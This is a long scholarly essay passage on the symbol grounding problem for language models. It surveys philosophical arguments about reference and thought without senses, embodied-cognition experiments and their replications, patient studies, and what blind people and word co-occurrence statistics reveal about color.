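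On this view, which philosophers call conceptual role theory, the meaning of a word like "stamp" lies mostly in how it relates to other concepts, such as payment, letters and delivery. Similarly, most people who use force = mass × acceleration can't say what force or mass ultimately consists of, but they know how the three quantities depend on one another, and the equation still means a good deal to them. According to Piantadosi and Hill, a model that has learned how stamps, letters and payment relate has acquired part of the meaning of "stamp". The octopus likewise knows part of what "coconut" means even though it doesn't know what a coconut looks like, much as people once knew a good deal about water without knowing that it was H₂O.

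They also explain why text could reveal such relations. People's concepts shape what they write, so a learner can infer those concepts from the writing, as astronomers worked out gravity from the movements of the moon. AlphaFold, an AI system from DeepMind that predicts the shapes of proteins, does something similar. Its training data included no zinc ions, yet it often puts the surrounding parts of a protein exactly where they would be if an ion were there.

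The same pattern of relations can fit many different things. If all I know about three unfamiliar words is that the first is more than the second and the second more than the third, they could describe heights, temperatures or prices. A larger web of relations rules out more candidates, but Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that something besides the web must explain why it fits our world rather than some other consistent one. Piantadosi and Hill have part of an answer, since people in this world wrote the text. But that answer relies on a connection to the world, through other people rather than the model's own senses. Piantadosi and Hill also accept reference as one aspect of meaning that matters for some words and not others, and they think that perception and action like ours may give machines the richest and most human understanding of language.

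Reto Gubelmann, a philosopher, argued in 2024 that the grounding problem does not arise for language models. He traces the problem to a theory of mind in which thinking consists of manipulating inner symbols, which then need something to give them meaning. He holds that words in a public language get their meaning from the norms for using them, and that language models need not contain such inner symbols. Harnad's paper gives this some support, because it exempts neural networks from the problem as long as they do not work as symbol systems. But Harnad had in mind networks that learn from sensory input, which a network that gets only text does not have. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that replacing symbols with lists of numbers makes no difference by itself. Gubelmann's case therefore depends on his account of meaning, and people who think that "dog" must connect to dogs will still need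 an explanation of that connection.

### Borrowed reference

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that part of the dispute comes from using one word, grounding, for several relations. The word "dog" could be grounded in any of these ways:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects "dog" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | actual dogs |
| Sensorimotor | stored sights, sounds and movements, such as stroking a dog |
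| Relational | other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | what a speaker and a listener agree they are talking about |
| Epistemic | a store of facts about dogs |

They argue that only referential grounding gets out of Harnad's circle, because the other four kinds, including the sensory grounding Harnad proposed, connect representations to other representations. A stored image of a dog is also inside the system, and we still need to explain what makes it an image of a dog.

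They illustrate this with an imaginary brain implant, the sensorigraph, that records everything a person perceives and every movement they make. Engineers give the implant to millions of people at birth and train a network to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. The network's word for "football" would be closely tied to the sight of a pitch and the feel of a kick. But the network would have had no more contact with a football than a language model has. It would only have learned to continue recordings that people produced. The recordings contain much more detail about the world than text does, though, and Coelho Mollo and Millière expect that such a network would produce more convincing language.

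One account of reference draws on theories of how brain states come to be about things. On this account, an internal state refers to a thing only if it carries information about it, as smoke carries information about fire. The state must also have acquired the function of carrying that information, through learning or natural selection, so it can be wrong. Smoke has no such function and can't be in error, but a cell in the visual system that evolved to detect edges is in error when it fires with no edge there.

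A language model gets its information about the world secondhand. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can talk about it because they learned the word from others, in a chain that leads back to people who worked with it. Coelho Mollo and Millière see the model as another link in that chain. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen make a similar argument. *Agentic Large Language Models* illustrates it with the Andromeda galaxy, which we can refer to because we belong to a community that uses the name.

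The function is harder to find, because predicting the next word is a task about text. A prediction is wrong when it differs from the next word in the document, even if the document is false. Coelho Mollo and Millière mainly appeal to training on human feedback. They argue that when raters reward truthful answers, the model acquires the function of stating facts, so a false statement fails the standard it was trained to meet. They think a prompt containing a few worked examples can create a temporary function of the same kind. Their argument doesn't clearly cover a language model with neither this training nor such a prompt.

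This reasoning has two weak points. Raters reward what they believe, so a model trained to please them may have acquired the function of sounding right instead of being right. Problems that a program checks avoid this, because faulty code fails its tests whatever anyone believes, but they are mostly about code and mathematics. The comparison with uranium is also imperfect. A person who has never seen uranium has seen metal, felt heat and been ill, and can use the words for those experiences to understand the new word, as in Harnad's zebra example. A text-only model borrows its whole vocabulary, and the central disagreement is whether reference can pass down the chain to a learner with no grounded words of its own.

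In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) argue that language models get around the grounding problem instead of solving it, by using content that people have already grounded. A person can read what others have written and also experience the world directly, while a model has only a processed version of the writing. They define a hallucination as a claim in a model's answer that an ideal reader could not have drawn from reliable sources, and they regard such errors as built into the design. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe largely the same facts, with human experience reaching the model through text, but they treat this as testimony, while Floridi, Jia and Tohmé treat it as borrowing. No experiment on the model's answers would decide between the two views.

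Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that referential grounding is the kind that matters but holds that the problem is still unsolved. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what reference achieves if it is not evidence of understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that it is, and say that a system could refer to things without understanding anything. This conclusion is modest, but it answers the charge that a model's words are about nothing.

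### Thinking without senses

Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, examines a version of the argument that is about thinking rather than words. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Language models have no senses.
2. Nothing can think unless it has, or once had, senses.
3. Therefore, language models cannot think.

The first premise depends on what counts as a sense. Chalmers mentions input from outside, conscious experience such as the look of red, and picture-like representation inside the system. If any input from outside is enough, a model that receives text has a sense. If a sense needs conscious experience, probably nobody can say today whether a model has one.

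He thinks the second premise is more clearly false, and argues against it by describing a "pure thinker". This is a being that can think but has never had any senses, including the sense of its own body, and can't form mental images. The idea goes back to the 11th-century philosopher Avicenna, who imagined a man created floating in the air with his eyes covered and his limbs apart, and claimed the man would still be aware of his own existence. Unlike the pure thinker, Avicenna's man has senses but isn't using them. The pure thinker might start with simple sums and later prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers.

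Nothing in this description seems contradictory, and Chalmers argues that we should accept such a being as possible unless we find a specific reason not to. He considers the obvious possible reasons, including the view of some psychologists that all concepts are partly made of sensory material and the view of some philosophers that all thought depends on the body or on links to the environment. He finds good support for applying each view to some thoughts, but little for applying it to all of them. The concept of red may well involve having seen red, but it's much harder to show that the concept of two involves having seen pairs.

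Chalmers concedes that a pure thinker could not fully grasp the concepts red, loud and painful. It would lack concepts that come from moving a body, such as walking and dancing, and would not know how to ride a bicycle. It might have a mathematical idea of space but not the one we get from looking around. It could not think of an object as "that one", because it perceives nothing to pick out. It also could not think about water or Barack Obama the way we do, because it has no connection to either. It could still think about itself, logic, causes and the general structure of a world outside it.

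Language removes some of these limits. If the pure thinker could read and write, sentences about Obama would connect it to him through the people who wrote them, and it could think about him much as most people do. It would still not fully grasp red. Chalmers compares it to Mary, a character in a thought experiment who knows every physical fact about color but has lived her life in a black-and-white room. People born blind likewise learn to use color words without seeing colors.

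The argument depends on the assumption that anything we can describe without contradiction is possible. Someone could once have described water without hydrogen, but that turned out to be impossible. Chalmers accepts that a discovery about the nature of thinking could overturn his conclusion in the same way. He describes a being that already thinks about numbers, but does not explain how it came to do so. He believes that a human born without any senses would very likely never develop thought. So senses may be necessary for a human child to become a thinker, even if they are not necessary for every possible thinker.

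Chalmers does not claim that language models think. In his 2023 debate slides, he distinguishes behaving as if one understands from having the experience of understanding, and he suggests that current models may do the first without the second. He thinks the further question of whether they really understand eventually becomes a question about what the word means.

### Models that take images or use tools

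Bender and Koller's argument covers systems trained only to predict text. They allow that a model could learn meaning from text combined with other data, to the extent that the data reflects what speakers intend. The link between the text and the other data matters more than the other data itself. In one of their examples, a model gets English text and a huge set of photos with nothing to connect the two, and they expect it to fail when someone asks how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Captioned photos provide that connection, and most leading systems now train on them. Human ratings and programming tests also give models information beyond the form of language. Anyone who uses the octopus example against a current model therefore has to argue that these additions give it too little to learn meaning from, which is an empirical question.

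Images also bring models closer to Harnad's proposal, since a network that learns to name the horses in photos does much of what he wanted a network to do. But he also wanted a system that could pass a "Total Turing Test", which requires it to handle the objects its words refer to as well as talk about them, and a model that only looks at photos would not pass. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that images alone do not guarantee reference, for the same reason that the sensorigraph recordings do not. In their view, a photo is another record that people made, and what counts is whether training gave the model the function of getting the world right. In a later blog post about their paper, they note that models have become more multimodal and that developers more often build them into systems that use tools.

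Tools make the most difference to Merrill and colleagues' result. Their learner fails because it must decide in advance what an expression means in every context, and can't check again when the question comes. A model that can run code can instead run the program for a particular n and read the answer, whatever M is. It still can't prove that M is infinite by running programs one at a time, but neither can a person with senses and a computer. Ma and Narayanan would count the program's output as grounding.

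Giving a model images or tools does not settle what Chalmers says about red. An image file reaches a model as a sequence of numbers, and so does a text description of the same file, so it is puzzling why only one of them would give the model a sensory concept. Chalmers leaves this open but leans toward the view that a text-only model that handles such descriptions well enough is already doing a kind of sensing. But if the full concept of red requires the experience of seeing it, a camera helps a model acquire that concept only if the model has experiences. A model without them would just become better at telling which things are red.

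## What human thinking takes from perception and movement

Many psychologists and neuroscientists think that when people understand a word, their brains partly re-run the perceptions and movements it describes. If understanding "kick" depends on re-running a kick, a language model, which has never kicked anything, can't understand the word as people do. But the re-runs might accompany understanding without contributing to it, and most of the experiments can't distinguish the two possibilities.

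### How a re-run could be a concept

Barsalou (1999), in *Perceptual symbol systems*, describes how a brain could build the concept of a car from experience. When a person looks at a car from the side, neurons in the visual areas respond to its shape and color, and the person attends to some of its parts, such as a wheel or a door. The brain stores a record of the neurons that were active for those parts and loses most of the rest. As the person walks around the car, looks under the hood and climbs in, the brain adds more records and links them by their place on the car. It links other records in time, such as those of pressing the gas pedal, hearing the engine roar, feeling the car shake and perhaps enjoying the sense of power.

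Each new car a person encounters adds records to the same store. When the person later reads the word "car" with no car in sight, the word reactivates some of these records in the visual, auditory and motor areas that were active around real cars. Barsalou calls this a simulation. A sentence about a car wash might bring back the look of wet paint, and a sentence about a breakdown might bring back the sound of an engine that won't start. Simulations are always incomplete and sometimes wrong. They can also be unconscious, so the account covers people who never see pictures in their heads.

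For Barsalou, the concept of a car is only the store of records plus the ability to produce re-runs from it. People use the same ability to recognize cars. They judge that the thing in the driveway is a car if they can produce a re-run that matches it well enough.

The rival view is that the brain translates perceptions into a separate code, much as a person might write "red, four doors" on a card. Psychologists call such a code amodal because it belongs to none of the senses. Barsalou objects that there is little direct evidence of an amodal code in the brain, that nobody has explained how the translation would work, and that the code would still have Harnad's grounding problem. He also rejects a theory, proposed by two groups of researchers in 1997, that people grasp meaning through lists of numbers computed from the contexts in which words appear. The theory was a forerunner of today's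 language models. As evidence against it, Barsalou cites experiments by Arthur Glenberg, the psychologist whose household questions GPT-3 later failed.

On Barsalou's strong thesis, a person who could produce no re-runs of cars would not have the concept of a car. A weaker thesis is that re-runs accompany concepts and perhaps add detail to them. Trott, in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 1)*, points out that they could even be like exhaust fumes, which an engine produces but doesn't need. He also suggests a position in between, that children need re-runs to understand language and adults learn to do without them. The strong thesis would give a reason to deny that language models understand words as people do, while the weak thesis would leave that open.

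### Nails, eagles and pictures

In the best-known test of embodied simulation, a participant reads "He hammered the nail into the wall", sees a picture of a nail, and says whether the sentence mentioned the object. The right answer is yes whether the pictured nail is horizontal, as it would be in a wall, or vertical, as it would be in a floor. If people say yes faster when the nail's position fits the sentence, they must have worked out the position even though the task didn't require it.

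Robert Stanfield and Rolf Zwaan reported this effect in 2001. Other researchers then used the same method to test other properties, including shape, color and loudness. For shape, an eagle has its wings spread in the sky and folded in its nest. For color, Joanne's coffee is brown if she always takes milk and black if she never does. For loudness, a crying baby is louder in the crib next to you than in a day-care center down the hall. In *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly*, Jones, Bergen and Trott (2024) list these experiments as the main behavioral evidence for simulation. They have since given the same materials to multimodal models.

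The effects have replicated unevenly. In *Revisiting Mental Simulation in Language Comprehension*, Zwaan and Pecher (2012) repeated the experiments on orientation, shape and color twice each, with participants recruited online. The advantage for matching pictures was larger for shape than for orientation. People were also faster when the color matched, whereas in the original experiment they had been faster when it did not.

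Zwaan (2013) reports that the orientation difference was statistically significant in both replications, but large samples can make even a trivial difference significant. He therefore also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. It was ambiguous for each replication alone and clearly favored an effect only when he combined them. *Investigating object orientation effects across 18 languages* (2025), a much larger test with nearly 4,000 people, reports no convincing advantage for matching orientation. So the evidence is fairly good for implied shape but poor for implied orientation, the property in the original nail example.

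Even a reliable effect would not prove the strong thesis. Jones and colleagues explain that a reader might first work out "horizontal nail" in some abstract or verbal form, which could then activate a visual memory of a horizontal nail. The reader would be faster with the matching picture, but the visual memory would have come after the understanding. The task may also encourage people to picture things they would not picture while reading a novel, because they know a drawing is about to appear.

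### Sentences and arm movements

In 2002, Glenberg and Michael Kaschak published experiments that seemed to connect understanding with the body more directly. Participants judged whether sentences made sense by moving a hand toward or away from themselves to press a button. "Art handed you the pen" describes a movement toward the participant, and "You handed Art the pen" describes one away. People responded faster when their own movement matched the direction in the sentence. In the first experiment, with 35 participants, the effect was 155 milliseconds, almost 9 percent of the average response time of 1,766 milliseconds. The pattern also appeared for sentences in which nothing physical changes hands, such as "Liz told you the story."

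Glenberg and Kaschak proposed that a listener understands the sentence by simulating the movement, which prepares the arm to move the same way. Psychologists often cited the result, known as the action-sentence compatibility effect, as evidence for embodied theories of language. But eight of the nine experiments Megan Papesh ran on it failed to show the effect, and other researchers knew of unpublished failures.

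In *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)* (Morey, Kaschak and colleagues, 2021), 18 laboratories retested the effect. Glenberg, Kaschak and Zwaan, who had built the case for embodied language, helped design the test. The group published its methods and criteria in advance. It would treat an effect below 50 milliseconds as too small to matter, and only one above 100 milliseconds as consistent with the earlier literature.

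The laboratories recruited 1,492 people, of whom 1,278 remained after exclusions, mostly for too many errors. Each person held down a key while listening to a sentence through headphones. A gray or black square on the screen showed which of two other keys to press if the sentence made sense. One of these keys was near the body and the other was farther away. Half of the 80 sentences were nonsense, such as "Art the pen handed you", and participants responded to those by keeping the first key down. The main measure was the time from the start of the sentence until the finger left the first key. In the 12 laboratories that tested native English speakers, the average times in milliseconds were:

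| | Response toward the body | Response away from the body |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence toward the body | 1,928 | 1,929 |
| Sentence away from the body | 1,941 | 1,942 |

If the effect were real, the matching cells (top left and bottom right) would have lower times than the other two. Both pairs average 1,935 milliseconds, with a statistical uncertainty of about half a percent, or roughly 10 milliseconds, in either direction. No laboratory found a significant effect. The six that tested highly proficient non-native speakers also found none, although they had to discard many sentences because of errors.

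Morey and colleagues conclude that their result undermines one source of evidence for embodied language but leaves the evidence from other behavioral methods and brain imaging untouched. That is fair, since they tested only one version of one experiment. But the original effect had seemed as large as well-established effects of word meaning on reading speed, and other researchers had run follow-up experiments before anyone tested it on this scale. Results from similar methods and similarly small groups of participants deserve less confidence than the number of such results suggests, at least until someone tests them in the same way.

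### What brain activity can show

Brain scans seem to avoid the difficulty of interpreting response times. In 2004 Olaf Hauk, Ingrid Johnsrude and Friedemann Pulvermüller had people silently read words such as "lick", "pick" and "kick" in a scanner that tracks blood oxygen, which rises where neurons are active. The strip of cortex that controls movement is laid out roughly as a map of the body. Words about the face, arm and leg activated areas in or near the parts of this map that were active when the same people moved their tongue, fingers or feet.

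Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza accepted findings of this kind in a 2008 paper but explained them differently. On their account, a reader first gets the meaning of "kick" from an abstract concept, and activity then spreads to the motor areas. Similarly, reading the word "lemon" can make a person's mouth water, but salivating isn't how the person knows what a lemon is. They proposed that the motor activity still enriches the concept on a particular occasion, by connecting the abstract idea of kicking to what a kick feels like, which is close to the weak thesis.

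Brain scans can't show which account is right, because the blood-oxygen signal lags several seconds behind neurons and a reader understands a word in well under a second. Electrodes on the scalp are faster and have picked up motor activity within about a quarter of a second. Supporters of simulation take this as a sign that the activity is part of understanding, but activity can also spread between connected areas in that time. Caramazza et al. (2014) note that investigators disagree about whether such findings support embodied cognition or are equally consistent with classical theories.

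Barsalou complained in 1999 that amodal theories can explain any finding after the fact, and the spreading account has some of that flexibility. But its predictions clearly differ from those of the strong thesis when a person can't re-run a movement. On the strong thesis, the re-run is part of the concept, so the person should lose some understanding of that action, and more than they lose for other kinds of words. They should still know what the word means if the re-run only follows understanding, as in the spreading account, though they might respond more slowly or lose some detail.

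Trott reviews several experiments that disturbed the motor system to test this. In a 2005 study, researchers used magnetic pulses on the scalp to disturb either the arm area or the leg area of the motor map. Participants then saw strings of letters and decided whether each was a real word. They recognized leg words faster than arm words after pulses to the leg area, and the reverse after pulses to the arm area. In another experiment, people tapped their hands or feet while keeping a list of words in mind. Hand tapping mostly impaired memory for words about arm actions, and foot tapping for words about leg actions.

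Trott regards these results as consistent with the strong thesis and hard to reconcile with the idea that re-runs are only a by-product. I think they show that the motor areas can influence how people handle action words, but none of the participants stopped understanding them. Recognizing "kick" as a real word takes less than knowing what it means, and people may remember a list of action words partly by rehearsing the movements. In the magnetic experiment, stimulating the leg area seems to have helped people with leg words, as would happen if activity also spread from the motor areas back to the words.

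### People who cannot re-run the movement

In eight experiments published in 2016, Gilles Vannuscorps and Caramazza tested people born without arms or with severely shortened ones, who had never been able to perform the hand and arm actions being tested. These participants perceived, predicted, understood and remembered the actions as efficiently as people with arms did. They should have had trouble if an observer can understand someone grasping a cup only by covertly imitating the grasp.

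The participants without arms even shared a small illusion with the other participants. People tend to see a moving arm slightly ahead of its real position, unless the position ahead would be awkward for a human body. Researchers had taken this illusion as a sign that observers simulate the movement with their own motor systems. But people without arms apparently learn what arms can do by looking at them.

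Vannuscorps and Caramazza later found a limit to this. They showed people born without arms films in which a few moving dots marked the joints of an actor's body. The participants recognized arm actions normally when the films were clear, but when the researchers degraded the films, the participants were worse at recognizing arm actions than leg actions. Being able to perform a movement therefore seems to help people recognize it when it is hard to see, but does not seem necessary otherwise. These results concern actions that people see, and understanding the word "grasp" could work differently.

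Patients with motor disorders provide evidence about whether understanding words depends on the brain's control of movement. In Parkinson's disease, the loss of cells that produce dopamine makes movement slow and difficult. Véronique Boulenger and colleagues reported in 2008 that a brief hidden preview of a word sped up responses to concrete nouns in patients off their medication, but had almost no effect for action verbs. Medication restored most of the benefit for verbs. David Kemmerer and colleagues tested meaning more directly in 2013. They asked 10 patients and 10 healthy people which verbs were most alike in meaning. The patients were as accurate as the healthy people about action verbs, on or off medication. They were slower, but equally slow with verbs that had nothing to do with action.

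Strokes have produced a similar division. Some patients with apraxia can no longer use a hammer or a comb properly, yet can name it and recognize when someone else is using it correctly. But Trott describes a 2003 study that points the other way. Patients with movement problems after damage to the right frontal lobe made more mistakes with action verbs than with nouns for things people mostly know by sight, and patients with damage to visual areas showed the opposite pattern. Strokes rarely damage only motor areas, though, so the patients may have lost other functions that verbs depend on. They also only had to decide whether the letters formed a word, not what it meant.

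A defender of the strong thesis could reasonably reply that the concept of kicking never lay only in the motor areas. In Barsalou's account, records come from every sense and from a person's own feelings, so someone who can't kick still has records of seeing a ball fly off a foot, hearing the impact and wanting to score. I find this plausible, but it makes the thesis much harder to test, because no patient has lost every sense and all movement, and with them every record. The patients do show that an adult doesn't need the motor part of these records to understand an action, and that is the part supporters of the claim about language models most often have in mind when they talk about a body.

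The cases also don't show that a person could understand actions with no experience of the world. Everyone Vannuscorps and Caramazza tested could see and could reach for things with their feet or mouth. The patients with Parkinson's disease had moved normally for decades before they developed it.

### Thinking after the loss of language

Other patients have lost language but kept other mental abilities. Aphasia is a loss of language after brain damage, usually from a stroke, and people with the most severe forms can neither produce nor understand sentences. According to Xie and Alanwar's summary of the research, arithmetic, algebra and reasoning about other minds all survive. If human thinking consisted of talking to oneself, these patients should have lost those abilities too.

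In 2005, Rosemary Varley and colleagues tested three men with large injuries to the left side of the brain and severe trouble with grammar. The men could not reliably use word order to tell who was chasing whom in a sentence such as "the lion chased the man", where either could be chasing the other. But all three could do arithmetic that depends on order, such as 12 − 5 and 5 − 12, and on brackets. Varley and Michael Siegal had earlier tested whether a man with severe aphasia could recognise false beliefs. He could work out what another person would wrongly think was in a box whose contents did not match its label.

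Brain imaging in healthy people fits these cases. Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues have found that the areas that respond to sentences respond little, if at all, when a person does arithmetic, and that a separate network in the frontal and parietal lobes handles much of the calculation. Language and reasoning seem to use largely different areas of the adult brain.

Language models learned from text by people who were using their whole brains, including the parts that calculate and the parts that work out what someone else believes. The models may have had to acquire some of the same abilities to predict that text, so learning from language doesn't necessarily limit them to what the brain's language areas do. The aphasia cases mean that a model's resemblance to those areas isn't evidence of whether it reasons like people. That has to be tested on the models themselves, because studies of stroke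 patients can't show what a model has learned.

Studies of aphasia also test only skills that people learned before they lost language. The three men in Varley's study probably learned arithmetic in part from teachers who talked to them. There is some evidence that language helps children learn to reason about other minds, even though adults who lose it can go on doing so. When a school for deaf children in Nicaragua expanded, the pupils turned the gestures they had used at home into a new sign language, and younger children who arrived later made its grammar richer. Xie and Alanwar cite the finding that adults who learned only the early form as children do worse on false-belief problems.

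Xie and Alanwar recommend that machines use language to communicate and to store shared knowledge, but think in some other format. They mention models that reason in lists of numbers or in images and do better on several tasks than models that reason step by step in writing. These models support the recommendation better than aphasia does, because a computer has no particular reason to divide its work as the brain does. Aphasia is more direct evidence against the idea that human thought is made of words, but it doesn't support the idea that thought is made of sights and movements. A man who can work through brackets after a stroke may be using an abstract code that belongs to neither language nor the senses.

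### From people to machines

Concluding from this research that language models can't think would require showing both that human concepts consist of re-runs and that no other system could do the same work with anything else. The experiments bear only on the first claim, and they don't settle it. An entry on grounded cognition in OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, is sympathetic to Barsalou but still lists as open whether the brain uses amodal symbols and whether re-runs are central or peripheral. It describes a common compromise in which an abstract code forms the core of a concept and the senses play a supporting role.

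Most of the evidence also comes from sentences about concrete things, such as nails and eagles. Trott knows of no positive evidence that readers simulate smells, and notes that researchers have studied concepts like hammers much more than concepts like justice. Barsalou proposes that people understand abstract words by re-running whole situations, including their own thoughts and feelings in them. OECS describes this account as more developed than the classical one, but also says that both sides understand remarkably little about abstract concepts. We therefore hardly know what people do when they reason about contract law, so we have little to compare a language model's reasoning with.

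The second step would fail for many purposes even if the strong thesis were true. Suppose people do work out that the nail is horizontal by replaying the sight of one. A program could get the same answer from a rule about walls, or from having read many descriptions of hanging pictures. Barsalou does think that the hardware affects the concept. He holds that concepts are records in the sensory and motor systems, so creatures with different bodies should have different concepts. That would support the claim that a language model's concepts differ from ours, but it wouldn't show that the model can do less.

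The experiments also don't test whether infants have to move to learn how space works, or whether adults need bodily feelings to decide well. Researchers have tested those questions in other ways. The research on words and actions can support the prediction that a system that has never seen or moved should differ from people most on details such as whether a pinch feels more like a squeeze or a scratch, and least on questions such as whether 12 − 5 equals 5 − 12.

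## What can be learned about the physical world from words alone

People born blind hear and read about colors all their lives without ever seeing one, so what they know about appearance gives some idea of how much language can teach about a sense the learner lacks. They are an imperfect guide to language models, because they have their other senses, a body and people to talk to. Trott, in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)*, adds that research on what blind people know about appearance is not meant to liken them to language models. But if people without sight understand words about sight, seeing can't be strictly necessary for understanding those words.

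### Color and animals without sight

In 1690 the philosopher John Locke argued that no explanation could make a blind person understand color. He thought someone who had only heard that marigolds are yellow might take "yellow" to be the name of their texture. In 1985 Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman reported evidence against this from their study of Kelli, a blind four-year-old. Kelli knew that physical objects have colors but ideas don't, and that only eyes can perceive color. She also knew that her dog was golden, milk was white and grass was green.

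Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested such knowledge in more detail with 20 adults born blind and 20 sighted adults. Participants sorted cards naming 30 animals, in Braille or print, into piles by shape, by skin texture and by color. For every pair of animals, the team calculated the share of each group that put the two in the same pile, then correlated the two groups' shares. A correlation of 1 would mean that the groups ranked all the pairs in the same order. The correlation was 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and only 0.35 for color. In a separate task, both groups ranked elephants and rhinos as larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted group consistently ranked bears as larger than cows.

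Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer how an animal looks from what kind of animal it is, rather than remembering descriptions they have heard. If they mainly remembered descriptions, they should know most about the features that are easiest to describe. Sighted participants found color easiest to describe, usually labeling a pile with one or two words such as "black and white", and shape hardest. Yet blind and sighted participants agreed most about shape and least about color. Blind participants' mistakes also fit the inference explanation. Thirty percent said that elephants have fur and 50 percent said that hippos do, which would be true of most land mammals. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe has the most different shape, most sighted people chose the parrot, while most blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Inferring from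 the kind of animal sometimes gave blind people the better answer. More than half correctly said that sharks have scales, as fish do, while most sighted participants said skin, since the scales are too fine to see easily.

This kind of inference works badly for color, because polar bears, swans and sheep are all white but have little else in common. Locke had suggested another explanation, that a blind person can connect the word "round" to things they have felt but has no experience to connect to "white". Kim and colleagues accept that their data can't fully rule this out. If Locke was right, a text-only model should be worse off than a blind person, since it has no experience to connect to "round" either.

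Trott describes a 2021 study in which Judy Kim and colleagues asked blind and sighted people for the usual colors of things and how likely two things of the same kind were to match in color. The blind participants were less sure of particular colors, but they agreed with the sighted participants that two stop signs probably match and two pairs of pants probably don't, and they gave similar reasons. Some blind participants who believed that polar bears are black explained that black absorbs heat in a cold climate. They had a good theory of why animals have the colors they do, but didn't know that polar bears have white fur.

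Other studies also find broad agreement with some detail missing. Armin Saysani and colleagues asked 12 people born blind and 20 sighted people to place nine colors on 17 scales, such as cold to hot and calm to angry. Some blind participants answered much as sighted people did and others did not, so they agreed less with one another than the sighted participants did. In an earlier study, *How the Blind Hear Colour* (2019), Saysani asked people to match colors to musical tones. Blind people's choices resembled sighted people's, except that they didn't distinguish red from green. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people blind from an early age also judge red to be heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people. The differences seem to be largest for animals, judging by *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual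 Representation Differences*, a preregistered study in which blind and sighted people mimed words and listed their features.

Knowledge that comes through language may also be stored in a different part of the brain from knowledge that comes through the senses. Alfonso Caramazza told the Harvard Gazette (2019) that in people born blind, the words "red" and "justice" activate the same brain areas, which handle information people get through language. He argued that red is as abstract to a blind person as virtue is to a sighted one.

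### Helen Keller

People often cite Helen Keller as proof that language can make up for missing senses. An illness left her deaf and blind at 19 months, in 1882. When she was six, her teacher Anne Sullivan held one of her hands under a water pump and spelled "water" into the other with finger signs. Keller later graduated from college and wrote books that freely mention colors and sounds.

Helen Keller mastered language, and wrote sensibly about sunsets and music, with almost no experience of seeing or hearing. But she didn't learn from words alone. She could feel, smell, taste, move and get hungry, and she had seen and heard for more than a year and a half. Before her teacher, Anne Sullivan, arrived, she already used her own gestures to ask her family for things. At the water pump, she felt the water while Sullivan spelled the word into her hand, which is close to what Harnad recommended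 for grounding a first word.

Blind people can also learn by touch much of what sighted people learn by looking. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* calls size and shape "remappable" because people can perceive them by touch as well as sight. Color isn't remappable in this way, but Keller wrote that she could understand how scarlet differs from crimson because she knew that an orange doesn't smell like a grapefruit.

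Some people doubted that this was understanding. In the 1930s the psychologist Thomas Cutsforth, who was blind himself, complained that schools taught blind children to use visual words with no experience behind them, a habit he called verbalism. Whoever was right about Keller, neither her case nor any other human case can show whether a learner with no senses at all could start learning, so the nearest thing to an experiment on words alone is a model trained on text.

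### How text carries the look of things

Text contains information about the physical world because the people who write it can see, hear and touch. People who have seen and felt snow write about white fields and frozen fingers. Across millions of writers, the words "snow", "white" and "cold" therefore appear in similar contexts, even if no single sentence states that snow is white and cold. A learner with only the text can recover this pattern without having seen or felt snow.

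van Paridon, Liu and Lupyan (2021), in *How do blind people know that blue is cold?*, measured the pattern for color words. A much simplified version shows how the method works. Suppose we count how often four words appear near "snow", "flame" and "paint" in a collection of stories, and get these invented numbers:

| | Near "snow" | Near "flame" | Near "paint" |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 1 | 8 | 1 |
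| cold | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| blue | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| red | 2 | 6 | 6 |

Each row is now a list of three numbers that represents a word. Subtracting the "cold" row from the "hot" row gives (−7, 7, 0), a direction that runs from cold to hot. The score of a color is the cosine of the angle between its row and this direction:

score = (direction · color) / (length of direction × length of color)

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. For blue, that is −7 × 5 + 7 × 2 + 0 × 6 = −21. Dividing by the two lengths, about 9.9 and 8.1, gives a score of about −0.26. For red, the score is about +0.32. Scores run from −1 to 1, and blue falls on the cold side and red on the hot side, although nobody counted how often "blue" appears next to "cold". The "paint" column doesn't affect the direction, because hot and cold things appear near paint equally often.

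The real lists have 300 numbers each, and a small neural network learns them by predicting which words appear near each other. van Paridon and colleagues computed scores for all nine colors on Saysani's 17 scales and compared them with the people's ratings. When a score was one standard deviation higher, sighted people's ratings were 0.68 standard deviations higher on average, and blind people's were 0.46 higher. Lists learned from fiction predicted the ratings best, even compared with lists learned from about ten times as much web text. The researchers suggest this is because fiction describes people as blue with cold or green with envy more often than news reports do.

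They also tested which sentences carried the information. Removing every sentence that contained both a color word and one of the scale words, such as "the fire was red hot", made no real difference to how well the scores predicted people's ratings. The researchers then asked students to name things that fit both a color and an adjective, such as something red and fast, and removed every sentence containing one of the 242 things that at least two students had named. The scores then predicted the ratings much less well. So the association between yellow and ripe probably depends less on sentences that state it than on sentences about bananas.

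Blind people may use patterns in how words appear together more than sighted people do. *Visual experience modulates the sensitivity to the distributional history of words* reports that blind people recognize a word faster when many other words appear in similar contexts, and that this effect is stronger than in sighted people.

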